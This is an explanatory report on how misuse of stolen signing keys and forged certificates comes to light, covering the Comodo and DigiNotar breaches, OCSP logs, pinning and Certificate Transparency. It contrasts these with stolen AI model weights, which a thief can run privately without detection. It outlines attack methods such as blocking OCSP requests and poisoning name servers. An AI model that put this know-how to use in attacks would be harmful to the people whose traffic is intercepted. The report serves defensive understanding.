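# Why misuse of stolen signing keys can be seen and use of stolen AI model weights may not be

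## What does a thief do with a stolen signing key, and what with stolen weights?

A signing key is a secret number that its owner uses to make digital signatures. Anyone can check those signatures with the public key, a matching number that the owner publishes. Model weights are the learned numbers that give an AI model its abilities. Both are stored in computer files, so a thief can copy either and leave the original in place, and the owner may not notice the theft. A common type of signing key takes up 32 bytes, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes.

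The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry into a break-in at Microsoft, uses the phrase "crown jewels" for signing keys, and RAND (2024), an American research organisation, uses it for weights. The comparison seems fair as a measure of value, but it may mislead about how an owner would learn of a theft, because the thieves' next steps differ. A thief with a signing key has to get somebody else's computer to accept a signature, while a thief with weights has to find a machine powerful enough to run them.

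### Making and checking a signature

*Preparing for and Responding to Certification Authority Compromise and Fraudulent Certificate Issuance* (Turner, Polk and Barker, 2012), a bulletin from the US standards institute NIST, describes Alice, who sends Bob signed orders to transfer money, and Eve, who wants to forge them. Here is how that case works with toy numbers and RSA, one of the standard signature schemes.

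Alice publishes two numbers, 33 and 3, and keeps a third, 7, secret. Her software reduces the order "pay Carol 100 euros" to a short number called a digest, in this example 4. It raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. This is the signature, which Alice sends with the order. Bob's software raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. It also computes the digest of the order it received and accepts the order because that is 4 too. If someone had changed 100 euros to 900 on the way, the digest would have been different, perhaps 5, and Bob's software would have rejected the order.

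The trick works because 3 times 7 is 21, and any number below 33, raised to the 21st power and divided by 33, leaves itself as the remainder. Numbers this small are insecure because anyone can factor 33 into 3 and 11, then use those factors to work out the secret 7 in a line or two of arithmetic. Real RSA keys replace 33 with a number of 600 digits or more, which makes factoring impractical.

Suppose Eve has copied Alice's signing key, 7. She writes an order to pay herself, with a digest of 5. To sign it, she raises 5 to the 7th power, which gives 78,125, and divides by 33. The remainder, 14, is the signature. Bob's software cubes 14 to get 2,744, divides by 33 and accepts the order because the remainder is 5, which matches the digest. Alice would have produced the same signature, so it doesn't show who computed it. Eve can compute it on her own computer without contacting Alice or Bob, but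 no money moves until she sends it to Bob.

### From a website to an authority the browser trusts

Bob also needs to know that 33 and 3 belong to Alice. On the web, browsers check who owns a public key with a certificate, a small file that ties the key to a website's name. An organisation called a certificate authority (CA) signs the file. *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) describes how certificates form a chain. The browser comes with a store of root certificates. A CA uses its root key to sign a certificate for an intermediate key, and uses the intermediate key to sign the certificates of websites.

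When someone opens a webmail site, the server sends its own certificate and the intermediate certificate. The browser checks that the site's certificate matches the name in the address bar. It then uses the intermediate public key to verify the signature on the site's certificate, uses the root public key to verify the signature on the intermediate certificate, and looks for that root in its store of trusted roots. The server must also prove that it holds the private key for its certificate. Some browsers then ask the CA whether it has revoked the certificate, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). If every check succeeds, the page loads without a warning.

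The relying party is the browser, server or service that checks a signature and acts on it, and here it is the browser. Hurst counts 43 CA owners in Google Chrome's programme, and a browser will ordinarily accept a certificate for any site from any of them. An attacker who can get one CA's signature onto a certificate for a bank or a mail provider does not need to attack the bank or provider itself. A certificate that verifies correctly but that the site's owner never agreed to is called a forged certificate.

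An attacker with a forged certificate must also get victims' browsers to connect to the attacker's server instead of the real one. This requires control of the system that turns site names into network addresses, as the certificate authority Comodo (2011) pointed out after it was itself attacked. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged in *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011) that an attacker with that control could impersonate the sites in a way most users would never detect. However, every victim's browser would receive a copy of the forged certificate.

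### How a token opens a mailbox

Web services use the same arithmetic to let people in. After a user logs in, an identity provider (the part of the service that keeps the user accounts) issues an access token, which is a short signed statement, roughly "the bearer is this user, until this time". The user's browser then sends the token, instead of the password, with each request to the mail server. *JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015) defines one widespread format as a means of representing claims "to be transferred between two parties", so the definition includes a recipient.

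Microsoft (2023) explains that the identity provider signs tokens with a private key and the mail server checks them with the public one. If the signature is valid, the server accepts the request without confirming with the identity provider that it issued the token. A thief with the private key can therefore create and sign a token for any user the key covers on their own computer, then present it to the mail server without needing a password or going through a login page. The Cyber Safety Review Board says the holder of such a key can grant itself access to anything within the key's domain.

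### Weights, and what it takes to run them

A toy model might have just two weights, 2 and −1. Given the inputs 3 and 4, it multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results, so its output is 6 − 4 = 2. A large language model turns text into numbers and puts them through billions of such multiplications, with some further steps between the layers, to choose the next token. (A token here is a piece of a word, unrelated to access tokens.) It adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Running a trained model in this way is called inference.

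Training, the search for good values of the weights, is the expensive part. RAND cites a reported $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, not counting the data and the research. A thief who copies the finished weights avoids all these costs but, by RAND's account, still needs computing power for inference and the model's architecture, the plan of which numbers multiply which. In 2024, RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, since it is small and many employees need to know it, and a thief might even infer it from the structure of the weights file. Once a thief has the weights, software that follows the architecture, and processors, RAND judges abuse of the model "without restrictions or monitoring" to be eminently feasible.

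Paying customers normally don't get a copy of the weights. The company keeps them on its own servers and customers send it questions over the internet, so it can see what they ask.

### Three kinds of break-in that people call key theft

News reports tend to say that hackers "stole the keys" when no key left the system. Who could have noticed depends a good deal on what the intruder actually had.

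In the Microsoft case, the intruders had a copy of the key. In 2023 a group that Microsoft then called Storm-0558, and that investigators link to China, used a key Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign its own access tokens and read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. Someone with a copy can sign anywhere, at any time, without using the owner's machines.

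In 2011 an intruder took control of the signing systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch CA. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the security company Fox-IT's report on the break-in, found that he had compromised all eight servers that ran DigiNotar's CAs. The private keys were in a hardware security module, a sealed device that signs on request and does not let key material out unencrypted. An operator had to insert a smartcard to activate a key. But on several servers the software signed lists of revoked certificates automatically at regular intervals, which required an active key, so the intruder could send the module his own certificates and get them signed. Fox-IT identified 531 forged certificates and did not think its list was complete. It also found hints that the intruder had tried to communicate with the module directly. The module's logs were gone by the time the investigators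 arrived, so the belief that no key was copied out rests more on how the hardware works than on any record.

The intruder at Comodo, also in 2011, had even less access. Comodo let partner companies, called registration authorities, vet customers and approve orders for certificates. The attacker got into one partner's account, created a new user there and ordered nine certificates. He supplied a public key of his own for each, as any customer would, and Comodo's system signed the certificates. Comodo reported that its CA systems and the keys in its hardware modules were never compromised, and Mozilla saw no sign that a root key had been compromised.

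A browser can't tell the results of these attacks apart, because the signatures are all valid. The owner has more evidence in some cases than in others. Comodo could compare nine orders in its own system, placed under a partner's name, with what the partner had really sent. DigiNotar had logs, but they were on servers that the intruder controlled, and he had deleted records from them. Turner and colleagues warn of this kind of tampering, and add that an intruder with that much control over a CA can also sign false revocation lists, which would make browsers treat the forged certificates as still valid. When the key itself is stolen, the owner has no record of what the thief signs. After the misuse of a partner account, a CA can revoke the forged certificates and warn those they name. After the other two kinds of attack, Turner and colleagues say, the CA's own certificate must be withdrawn,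 and all its customers need new ones.

An attacker can also get a private key without a break-in, by computing it from public information. Turner and colleagues put such an attacker in the same class as one who copies the key, and in 2012 they thought such an attack unlikely for properly made keys. It looks more likely now. From 15 March 2027, Chrome plans to stop trusting publicly trusted website certificates issued under CA keys of one very common type, P-256. Hurst connects the decision with findings that AI companies have disclosed about cryptography in current use, though nobody has said publicly what the advance is. However well the owner had protected a key computed this way, there would be no intrusion to detect.

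A similar distinction applies to weights. Someone who takes over a customer's account and misuses a hosted model is in roughly the position of the Comodo attacker, because the weights file has not left the company's systems and every query still passes through its servers. From here on, this report deals with the harder case, exfiltration, in which the thief copies the file out of the owner's systems.

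### When misuse becomes visible

Milner, Cremers and colleagues (2017), in *Automatically Detecting the Misuse of Secrets*, start from an observation that is close to a truism. If an attacker obtains a secret silently and then does nothing visible with it, nobody can detect the compromise. What saves the defender is that most attackers want something, such as a login or a document, that they can get only by using the secret on somebody. From that starting point, and from the incidents above, one can draw up four conditions for misuse to come to light:

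1. The thief must present the stolen or forged thing to another party.
2. That party checks it or records it.
3. The rightful owner, or the public, can read the record.
4. Someone looks.

Real systems fail at different points on this list. Gmail shows users their current sessions, so the owner can see a stranger's login, but Milner and colleagues note that people ignore such notices or cannot remember when they last logged in. In the Microsoft case, customers could read the log of mailbox access only with a premium licence. The US State Department, which had bought one and written its own alert rule, raised the alarm.

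Someone who sees a message signed with a stolen key must still recognise it as misuse, which is hard because the signature is valid. Sometimes the design of a system can help. Milner and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob each count the messages between them and put the count in every message. If Eve sends Bob a message with Alice's stolen key, Bob's count goes up and Alice's does not, so they discover the misuse when they next compare counts. But an attacker with both their keys could send each of them extra messages until the counts agreed again. Milner and colleagues therefore replace the count with random numbers. Each message carries a new one, together with a running digest of those that both sides have used before. Eve cannot return the digest to an earlier state, so the mismatch shows once she stops intercepting their messages. This method needs no human judgement and raises no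 false alarms, but it does need a second party, here Bob, who received something and kept a record of it.

The claim to test is that private use of stolen weights fails the first condition. On this view, a thief who runs a copied model on their own processors and keeps the output to themselves would present nothing to anyone, so it would not matter how well others checked, logged or looked. The claim does not cover a thief who publishes the file or sells access to the model, because that does show it to other people.

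## How were the forged Comodo and DigiNotar certificates found?

Comodo itself found its nine forged certificates on the day it signed them, and revoked them before the attacker had tested one. DigiNotar's staff found some of the intruder's certificates after nine days, but missed others and gave no public warning. One of those they missed was for google.com. Someone used it for most of August 2011 to intercept Google traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, until a Gmail user there posted a browser warning on a help forum.

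In 2011, Certificate Transparency (CT), the system of public logs that anyone can now search for forged certificates, did not exist yet, so Google could not look up which certificates CAs had issued for its name. Finding the forged certificates depended on the CAs' private records and on what happened in the victims' browsers.

### Nine orders in one evening

The Comodo attacker ordered the certificates between 6 and 8 pm on 15 March 2011. Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011) lists three certificates for login.yahoo.com and one each for www.google.com, mail.google.com, login.skype.com, login.live.com (a Microsoft login page), addons.mozilla.org (where Firefox users get extensions) and "global trustee". Comodo counts "global trustee" as one of the seven domains, although it is not a website.

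According to Mozilla, an internal check at Comodo turned up the orders almost immediately. Comodo did not describe the check in its incident report, but Andy Steingruebl of PayPal pointed out that it could work because partners' orders passed through Comodo's own system. He was writing on Mozilla's policy mailing list, in the thread *Web Browsers and Comodo Announce A Successful Certificate Authority Attack* (Schultze, 2011). If Comodo had let the partner sign certificates with its own intermediate CA, Comodo would not have had the same view of the partner account's activity.

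An earlier safeguard had failed. Comodo had told Mozilla that, for the vast majority of its partners, it sent an automatic email to an address connected with the domain and waited for a reply. Such an email to Google or Yahoo would presumably have stopped the orders before Comodo signed the certificates. In the same thread, Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla said Mozilla had asked Comodo why the check had not worked for this partner.

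Comodo checked its OCSP records to find out whether anyone had used the certificates. When a browser checks a certificate's status, it sends the serial number to a server run by the CA, called a responder. The responder returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown", and the CA can log the time and the sender's address. So a CA can sometimes see that a forged certificate is in use, even though the attack takes place elsewhere.

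Comodo's responder, which reports whether a certificate has been revoked, received two requests besides the tests by Comodo and the companies it had warned. One came from the attacker's address and the other from an address very close to it. Comodo knew that the attacker had collected at least one certificate, for Yahoo. According to Comodo, the responder returned "revoked" when he first tested that certificate, and the Iranian site on which he tested it soon went offline.

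Jacob Appelbaum, a developer at the Tor Project, which makes software for anonymous browsing, thought Comodo was inferring too much from this. He explained in the project's *Detecting Certificate Authority compromises and web browser collusion* (2011) that an attacker who can redirect a victim to a fake Yahoo site can also intercept the OCSP request. Most browsers at the time loaded the page if they got no usable answer, so the attacker only had to return a server error. A free tool called sslstrip had automated this kind of attack since 2009.

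An empty log could therefore mean that nobody had attacked, or that an attacker had blocked the requests to the responder. Mozilla accepted that blocking was possible, though neither it nor Comodo found any sign of it. The attacker's own test reached the responder, which suggests he was not blocking requests at that stage. That is probably better evidence than the absence of later requests.

### What the block lists gave away

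Google and Mozilla wrote the serial numbers of the forged certificates directly into their browsers because an attacker could easily defeat revocation. Comodo had told Mozilla about the attack at 9.47 pm GMT on 16 March, about a day after it happened. Mozilla kept quiet while it prepared an update, partly because it feared that attackers would try to block the fix if they knew about it. But Appelbaum was reading the changes to both browsers' code, which is public.

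That same evening Appelbaum noticed a new function in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, that rejected any certificate with one of six serial numbers. A serial number does not identify the website or the CA, but a CA that revokes a certificate normally adds its number and the date to a public revocation list. Appelbaum wrote a program, crlwatch, to download nearly all of these lists and search them for the numbers in Chromium. He found the lists through a survey of certificates by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Mozilla's patches gave him more numbers, several of which matched nothing until he removed two leading zeros that Firefox stored but the revocation lists left out.

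Every matching certificate came from one issuer, apparently a Comodo reseller, and had been revoked on 15 March. Two competing browser makers had then decided, at about the same time, that revocation was not enough. Appelbaum inferred that an attacker had obtained certificates for important sites. He could not tell which sites, because revocation lists don't contain site names. One of his guesses was Facebook, but the attacker had not ordered a certificate for it. He later found that Mozilla's patch already contained the CA's name.

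Appelbaum contacted Google and Mozilla and agreed to wait until 22 March before publishing. The companies later asked for another day so that Microsoft could finish its fix. Comodo published its account eight days after the attack. Mozilla later called its silence "the wrong decision" and said it should have told users sooner.

Appelbaum could work backwards only because Comodo had noticed the certificates, revoked them and told the browser makers. Wilson remarked that, having revoked them, Comodo would have found it much easier to say nothing. In an exchange with Appelbaum (2011) in *SSL CA compromise in the wild*, the security researcher Peter Gutmann raised a different problem: a CA can revoke only the certificates it knows it has issued, and there could be any number of others. Four months later, DigiNotar kept quiet about its forged certificates and did not know which ones it had issued.

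### DigiNotar's missing records

The intruder broke into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011 and reached the network with the CA servers on 1 July. After a week of failed attempts, he got his first certificates signed on 10 July, and by midnight he had 283. DigiNotar had an automatic daily test that compared the certificates it had issued with its administrative records. The test should have detected his certificates the next day, but it had stopped working. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that staff got it running again on 19 July, and it immediately showed a mismatch.

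DigiNotar revoked 128 certificates on 19 July, 129 on 21 July and 75 on 27 July, according to Fox-IT's interim report on the case, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (Prins, 2011). The intruder was still active during this time. When staff started the console of one CA server on 20 July, they saw it issuing forged certificates and shut the machine down. At the end of the month, after an outside security firm had also investigated, DigiNotar believed it had the problem under control.

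The three batches add up to 332, the same number of forged certificates that Fox-IT later found in DigiNotar's databases, so DigiNotar had apparently revoked every forged certificate in them. But the intruder had deleted records. Fox-IT's total of 531 comes from the servers' logs, which include 199 certificates missing from the databases. One of these was the google.com certificate that the attackers later used. A CA needs a certificate's serial number to revoke it, and DigiNotar's logs recorded the names on the certificates but not the serial numbers. The google.com certificate's serial number survived only in a database file that Fox-IT recovered after someone had deleted it from the server.

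Both of Fox-IT's reports give a total of 531 forged certificates, although some other accounts give 534. The daily figures in the final report add up to 531: 283 on 10 July, 124 on 18 July and 124 on 20 July. The list may be incomplete because Fox-IT recognised the forgeries only by their odd names. Some were for famous sites that were not DigiNotar customers, and a few were for invented sites whose names were boasts in Persian, one reportedly meaning "great cracker". This method would have missed any forgeries with ordinary-looking names. Fox-IT also found 236 serial numbers in the databases that it could not match to any certificate or log entry. Many of these probably belonged to the signings whose certificates were missing, but software errors may explain others.

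DigiNotar found another warning sign on 28 July: someone in Iran had been checking the status of a forged certificate for login.yahoo.com. All eight status requests came from one address, the first less than two hours after the intruder made the certificate. Hoogstraaten and colleagues later linked the address to the intrusion, so the intruder was most likely testing the certificate. DigiNotar still did not warn the public, and the mass interception of Google users began a week after the discovery.

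A writer on Freedom to Tinker, a technology policy blog, concluded that DigiNotar seemed to have planned never to disclose the break-in. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, judged in its paper *Operation Black Tulip* that immediate reporting would have limited the damage considerably. That seems right for a report in July, when browser makers could still have stopped trusting DigiNotar before most victims connected to a fake Google.

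### The check that the forged certificate failed

On 28 August a customer of the Iranian internet provider ParsOnline wrote on a Google support forum that Chrome was blocking Google's website with a certificate warning. He posted the details of the certificate.

The forged Google certificate passed the ordinary checks. It covered every address ending in google.com. DigiNotar's key had signed it, its chain led to a root in the browser's store, and it was not due to expire until 2013. DigiNotar's revocation responder gave its status as "good". A browser that made only these checks would have loaded the fake page without a warning.

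Chrome made one more check for Google's sites, called pinning. A pin is an entry in a list, inside the browser, of the only keys it will accept for a given site. ImperialViolet's *Public key pinning* (2011), a blog post by the Chrome developer Adam Langley, had announced the feature on 4 May, less than four months before. It works like this:

1. Chrome takes the chain of certificates that it has just verified, from the website's own certificate up to the root.
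2. From each certificate it extracts the public key, along with a description of the type of key, and computes a digest of the two together.
3. It looks up the website in its built-in list. For most Google sites the list held the digests of keys belonging to Google's own intermediate CA and to three commercial names, Verisign, Equifax and GeoTrust.
4. If at least one digest from the chain is on the list, the page loads. Otherwise Chrome stops with a fatal error.

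In this example, with digests shortened to two characters, the list for google.com is 3a, 71, 9c and e4. Google's real chain gives 5d, 71 and c8, and the page loads because 71 is on the list. The forged chain gives 08, b2 and 5f, none of which is on the list, so Chrome blocks the page even though every signature in the chain is valid. Making another certificate at DigiNotar would not have helped the intruder, because its chain would also have contained DigiNotar's keys. He would have needed a signature that led back to one of the listed keys.

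Langley explained that Chrome computes digests of keys rather than whole certificates because CAs often reissue their own certificates with the same key but a new expiry date or other changes. A browser may therefore find a different version from the one the browser's makers expected, but the key will be the same, since only one key can verify the signature on the certificate below it.

Palmer (2011) notes in *Diginotar broken arrow as a tour-de-force of PKI fail* that Chrome did not let the Gmail user in Iran click past the warning. If it had, he might never have written to the forum, because people often click past warnings when they can. When BankDirect, a bank in New Zealand, accidentally let a certificate expire, all but one of 300 users continued past the browser's warning, according to ENISA.

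Pinning had gaps. Companies and antivirus programs install their own root certificates on computers to inspect traffic, and Chrome lets any manually installed root override the pins. The list Langley described also covered only Google's sites, so Chrome would presumably have accepted a DigiNotar certificate for Yahoo or Facebook. Firefox already made a similar check, but only when it fetched its own updates, comparing the issuer of the server's certificate with the expected one. This is one reason Mozilla thought the Comodo attacker could not have tampered with those updates.

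Other users soon posted similar reports. On 29 August the German government's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, which contacted DigiNotar, and DigiNotar revoked the google.com certificate that evening. Prins writes in one place that DigiNotar discovered and revoked the certificate on 29 July, but elsewhere in the same report he gives 29 August. The August date is correct. Hoogstraaten and colleagues also give it, and they found "good" answers for the certificate in the OCSP log until just after 7 pm that day, so DigiNotar can't have revoked it a month earlier.

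On 3 September the Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and most of the browser makers that still trusted the company then did the same. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

### Counting victims from OCSP requests

The forum post showed that someone was attacking Google users, but not how many users were attacked. Fox-IT could estimate the number from DigiNotar's OCSP log, because many victims' browsers had sent DigiNotar requests to check the forged certificate. The log for May to August held about 27 million requests. Fox-IT searched it for the serial number of the google.com certificate and looked up the country and internet provider of each IP address that had sent a matching request.

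The first three requests came within an hour on 30 July, from an address that also appeared in the records of the break-in. (The final report's timeline says 27 July, but its table of the log, which gives times to the second, says 30 July.) Just after 3 am on 4 August, requests began coming from many addresses. By the time DigiNotar revoked the certificate, its responder had returned "good" 654,313 times, to 298,140 addresses.

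Prins reported that more than 99% of the addresses were in Iran. The final report puts the figure at 95%, which matches the share of requests that came from Iran (634,665 of 665,974). The share of addresses may be a little higher, since the final report also mentions about 6,000 addresses abroad, which would be only 2% of the total. The difference hardly matters, because when Fox-IT sampled the foreign addresses, it found mostly proxies and other relay services that people in Iran might have used to get around censorship.

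Those relays also gave Fox-IT a clue to the method. Equipment inside Iran that diverted traffic on its way to Google should not have affected people whose connections ran through an encrypted tunnel to another country. But many of them may still have used a local server to turn the name google.com into a network address. These servers store answers for a limited time. An attacker can flood one with false answers until it stores one, and the server then sends everyone who uses it to the fake site until that answer expires. This would also explain why the number of requests repeatedly climbed and then suddenly dropped. Hoogstraaten and colleagues considered this the most likely method but could not prove it.

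The 298,140 addresses are at best a rough guide to the number of people affected. The true number of victims could be higher, because a family or an office may share one address, or lower, because one person may use several addresses over a month. Some older browsers, such as Internet Explorer 6, did not send OCSP requests, so their users are missing from the count. ENISA adds that attackers could have blocked or faked requests. Browsers can also store an answer and reuse it, so one request may stand for many visits, and someone who moved to a new address in the meantime might not appear under it.

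Shostack + Friends Blog's *Diginotar Quantitative Analysis ("Black Tulip")* quotes Cem Paya, another critic of the method, who called the exercise a "half-baked attempt at forensics" that gave a very limited picture of the users affected. The blogger agreed that Paya had found flaws, but asked what Paya thought the true number was. That is a fair question, since several of the errors lead to an undercount, and it would take a lot of shared addresses or missing browsers to change the conclusion that this was a mass attack on people in Iran. Each request in the log means that a browser had received the forged certificate, but the log does not show whether someone then read that person's mail or took their password.

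DigiNotar could have found the attack in the same log weeks earlier. Its responder answered "good" about a certificate the company had no proper record of, as the standard said it should. Markham (2011), in the same mailing-list discussion as Palmer, quoted the relevant passage, which says that "good" means the CA has not revoked the certificate, but not necessarily that it ever issued it. Any request about an unknown serial number was still a possible sign of forgery, and from 4 August there were on average about 25,000 a day for the google.com certificate alone. Nobody seems to have been comparing the serial numbers in the log with the list of certificates DigiNotar had issued. Fox-IT set up that comparison when it arrived on 30 August, and from 1 September the responder answered "revoked" for every serial number not on the list.

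The log also contained 545 requests for eight other unknown serial numbers. Fox-IT could not match these numbers to any certificate and thought the requests might have come from the attacker's tests or from much smaller attacks. If there were small attacks, nobody has identified the victims. The attack on hundreds of thousands of people led to one forum post, so a more careful attacker with few targets might have gone unreported.

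### Luck, and the attempt to do without it

Comodo was lucky that the attacker ordered certificates for some of the best-known sites in the world, all in one evening and through a system that Comodo was watching. Discovering the DigiNotar forgery took more luck, because it depended on a victim who used Chrome, was trying to reach Google, could still get to the support forum and chose to post there. Engert (2012), in *Web security, and how to prevent the next DigiNotar*, argued that the attack came to light only because one organisation controlled both the browser and the website under attack. Google knew which CAs it used and could build that knowledge into every copy of Chrome. Yahoo had no browser, so if the attackers had instead used one of the 19 certificates the intruder had made for Yahoo's login page, Chrome would probably have shown no warning.

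Langley had invited other large, high-security sites to write to him if they wanted to be on Chrome's list, but this could not work for millions of websites. On 21 September 2011, less than a month after the forum post, *Certificate Pinning Extension for HSTS* (Evans and Palmer, 2011) proposed letting each website set its own pins. A later draft, *Public Key Pinning Extension for HTTP* (Evans, 2013), did this with an extra line that the server sends with its pages. The line contains digests of the keys that the site expects to use and the length of time the browser should remember them. If a later connection to the site produces a chain with none of those keys, the browser refuses the connection.

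The first visit is unprotected because the browser has no stored key to compare. A more serious problem is that an owner's mistake can lock visitors out. Suppose a shop has browsers store its keys for 60 days after each visit, then loses the keys, including the spare, in a disk failure. It can get a new valid certificate within minutes, and new customers will be able to connect, but recent customers' browsers will refuse to connect for up to 60 days. The shop cannot tell those browsers to delete the old keys, since it could only do so over the connection they are refusing. An intruder who controls the server for an afternoon could do the same damage on purpose by having browsers store keys that only he has.

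A site owner who never loses a key can still pin the wrong one. In 2011, Langley warned of one way this could happen. Valicert, an older CA, had also signed the root certificate of GoDaddy, a large CA, so that old browsers would accept it. A site that pinned Valicert's key would work in those browsers but not in newer ones, which stopped at GoDaddy's root before reaching Valicert's.

Forged certificates for any particular site are rare, but sites routinely lose keys or change CA, so for most owners pinning was more dangerous than the forgeries it was meant to stop. Gamache and Wall, in *Certificate and Public Key Pinning*, a guide from the web security organisation OWASP, now advise that in nearly all cases pinning creates much more risk than reward. In 2019 Chrome removed support for pins set by websites. By then it required new certificates to appear in Certificate Transparency's public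 logs, where site owners could look for forgeries without the risk of locking out their own visitors.

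## How does a public log expose a forged certificate, and when does it fail?

Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Safari now refuse a website's certificate unless it comes with signed receipts from public logs. To get one of these browsers to accept a forged certificate, an attacker normally has to submit it to the logs first, where anyone can see it, including the site's owner. Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper, all at Google, described this system in a June 2013 specification called RFC 6962, with the DigiNotar attack in mind.

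A log accepts any certificate that leads back to a root on its list, without checking whether the site's owner agreed to it. It therefore accepts a forged certificate as readily as a real one, and the owner has to spot the forgery.

### From an order to a log entry

When an online shop orders a certificate, the process usually runs like this:

1. The CA confirms that the shop controls its domain. It then signs a precertificate, which has the contents of the final certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it.
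2. The CA sends the precertificate to several logs.
3. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which contains the log's identity, the time, and a signature covering the time and the certificate's contents.
4. The CA copies the SCTs into the final certificate, signs it and gives it to the shop.
5. When a customer connects, the browser checks each SCT against its built-in list of logs and their public keys.

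The precertificate is needed because each SCT covers the contents of the certificate, and the certificate has to contain the SCTs. Without the precertificate, each would have to be finished before the other.

Chrome requires SCTs from two logs, or from three if the certificate lasts more than 180 days, and at least two organisations must run those logs. According to Encryption Consulting's *What Certificate Transparency Is and Why It Matters*, Chrome 148, released in May 2026, stopped accepting SCTs that arrive with an OCSP response, so they must now be in the certificate or in the messages that open the connection. An SCT doesn't count if its signature fails the browser's check, even if the log has the entry. The mailing-list thread *Ongoing CT Logging Mistakes by CAs* describes CAs that caused this failure by leaving out or garbling one field when they copied an SCT into a certificate.

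For years a CA could still issue an unlogged certificate for use outside browsers. Chrome's policy now forbids this, and DigiCert told its customers that CAs must log all precertificates and final certificates for websites by 15 June 2026. The rule binds honest CAs, but an intruder with a CA's key can ignore it. He still has to log a forged certificate if he wants browsers to accept it, because they check for logging themselves.

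An SCT was originally only a promise to add a certificate to the log within a limit called the maximum merge delay, typically 24 hours. Some newer logs add the certificate before they sign the SCT. *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th* (Valsorda, 2026) describes an overload at one of these logs, run by Valsorda's company Geomys. Somebody had begun copying certificates into it from elsewhere, raising submissions from about 20 a second to between 100 and 400. The log rejected most submissions for half an hour. But it signed each SCT only after the certificate was in the published log, so the overload left no SCT without a published certificate. Every certificate the log accepted was added within 60 seconds, which was its limit.

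### A log with four entries

A log's operator could delete an entry or backdate a new one. RFC 6962 makes this detectable by arranging the entries in a Merkle tree, in which one short number depends on every entry.

Suppose a log holds four certificates, whose digests are 12, 45, 30 and 81. Real logs compute 32-byte digests with a function called SHA-256. This example uses a simpler rule, which combines two numbers by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 5, adding the results and taking the remainder after division by 97.

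```
          57
        /    \
      67      10
     /  \    /  \
   12   45  30   81
```

Combining 12 and 45 gives 36 + 225 = 261, which leaves a remainder of 67. Combining 30 and 81 gives 495, which leaves 10. Combining 67 and 10 gives 251, which leaves 57. The top number, 57, is the root of the tree (unrelated to a CA's root certificate). The log regularly issues a signed tree head, which is a signed statement of its size and current root.

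To prove that the third certificate is in the log, the operator supplies only 81 and 67, which form an inclusion proof. The person checking computes the certificate's digest, 30, combines it with 81 to get 10, and combines 67 with 10 to get 57, which matches the signed root. If the certificate's digest had been 31, the same steps would have given 13 and then 72, which doesn't match. Anyone could find false numbers that work with this toy rule, but nobody knows how to do that with SHA-256.

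The proof needs one 32-byte digest for each level of the tree below the root, and each extra level doubles the number of entries. A log with 2^30 entries, a little over a billion, has 30 such levels, so a proof takes 960 bytes. The whole log would be about a terabyte if each entry were a kilobyte. *Certificate Transparency Search*, from ctlogs.dev, counts 84 active logs and 127.4 billion entries in all, for 30.1 billion certificates. That is about four entries per certificate, since CAs use several logs and other people copy entries between them.

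A second kind of proof, a consistency proof, shows that the operator has only added entries to the log. Suppose the log had three entries yesterday, and its root was 67 combined with 30, which is 60. Today it has four entries and its root is 57. The operator supplies 67, 30 and 81. Anyone who kept yesterday's root can check that 67 and 30 combine to give 60. They can then combine 30 and 81 to get 10, and 67 and 10 to get today's root, 57. Because the same 67 and 30 produce both roots, the first three entries have not changed. With a real digest function, no set of numbers would have fitted both roots if the operator had replaced the first certificate overnight.

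### Two versions of one log

Consistency proofs do not expose a dishonest operator who keeps two logs under one name. The operator could show the victims a log with a forged certificate and show everyone else a log with a harmless certificate in its place. If the third entry in the example, 30, is the forgery and the harmless certificate has the digest 50, the victims get a tree with the root 57 and everyone else gets one with the root 66. Each version can grow for years and pass every consistency proof.

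A log operator can show different versions of the log to different parties. *CTng* (Kong, Damon and colleagues, 2026) calls this a split-world attack and proposes a redesign of CT partly because of it. Two signed tree heads with the same size and different roots would prove the operator's dishonesty, but someone has to have both. Researchers have proposed that browsers and monitors exchange the tree heads they see, which is called gossip, but browsers never adopted it widely.

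A browser doesn't normally ask a log for an inclusion proof, because doing so on every visit would tell the log's operator which sites the user reads. Chrome checks the signatures on the SCTs and looks up only a small random sample of them in Google's own record of what the logs contain. Everyone else is protected mainly by the requirement that SCTs come from two log operators. A hidden certificate would load only if each operator lied or lost control of its keys.

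### Who reads the logs

On 14 September 2015 Thawte, a CA brand owned by the security company Symantec, signed a precertificate for google.com and www.google.com that Google had not requested. Google found it in two logs, one of its own and one run by DigiCert, and announced the discovery four days later. Symantec said its staff had made it during an internal test. The precertificate was valid for one day, and Google had no reason to think anyone had used it against users.

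Symantec first reported 23 such test certificates, covering Google, the browser maker Opera and three other organisations. Google then searched the logs for a few minutes and found more. Symantec looked again and counted another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for unregistered domains. Because of the logs, outsiders no longer had to rely on a CA's account of its own mistakes, as they largely had with DigiNotar.

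Google was lucky that the Thawte precertificate was for an Extended Validation certificate, a more expensive kind for which the CA checks the company's legal identity. Chrome required logging only for that kind at the time, so an ordinary certificate from the same test might never have reached a log. In response, Google demanded that Symantec log every certificate it issued from June 2016, and Chrome extended the rule to all CAs for certificates issued after 30 April 2018.

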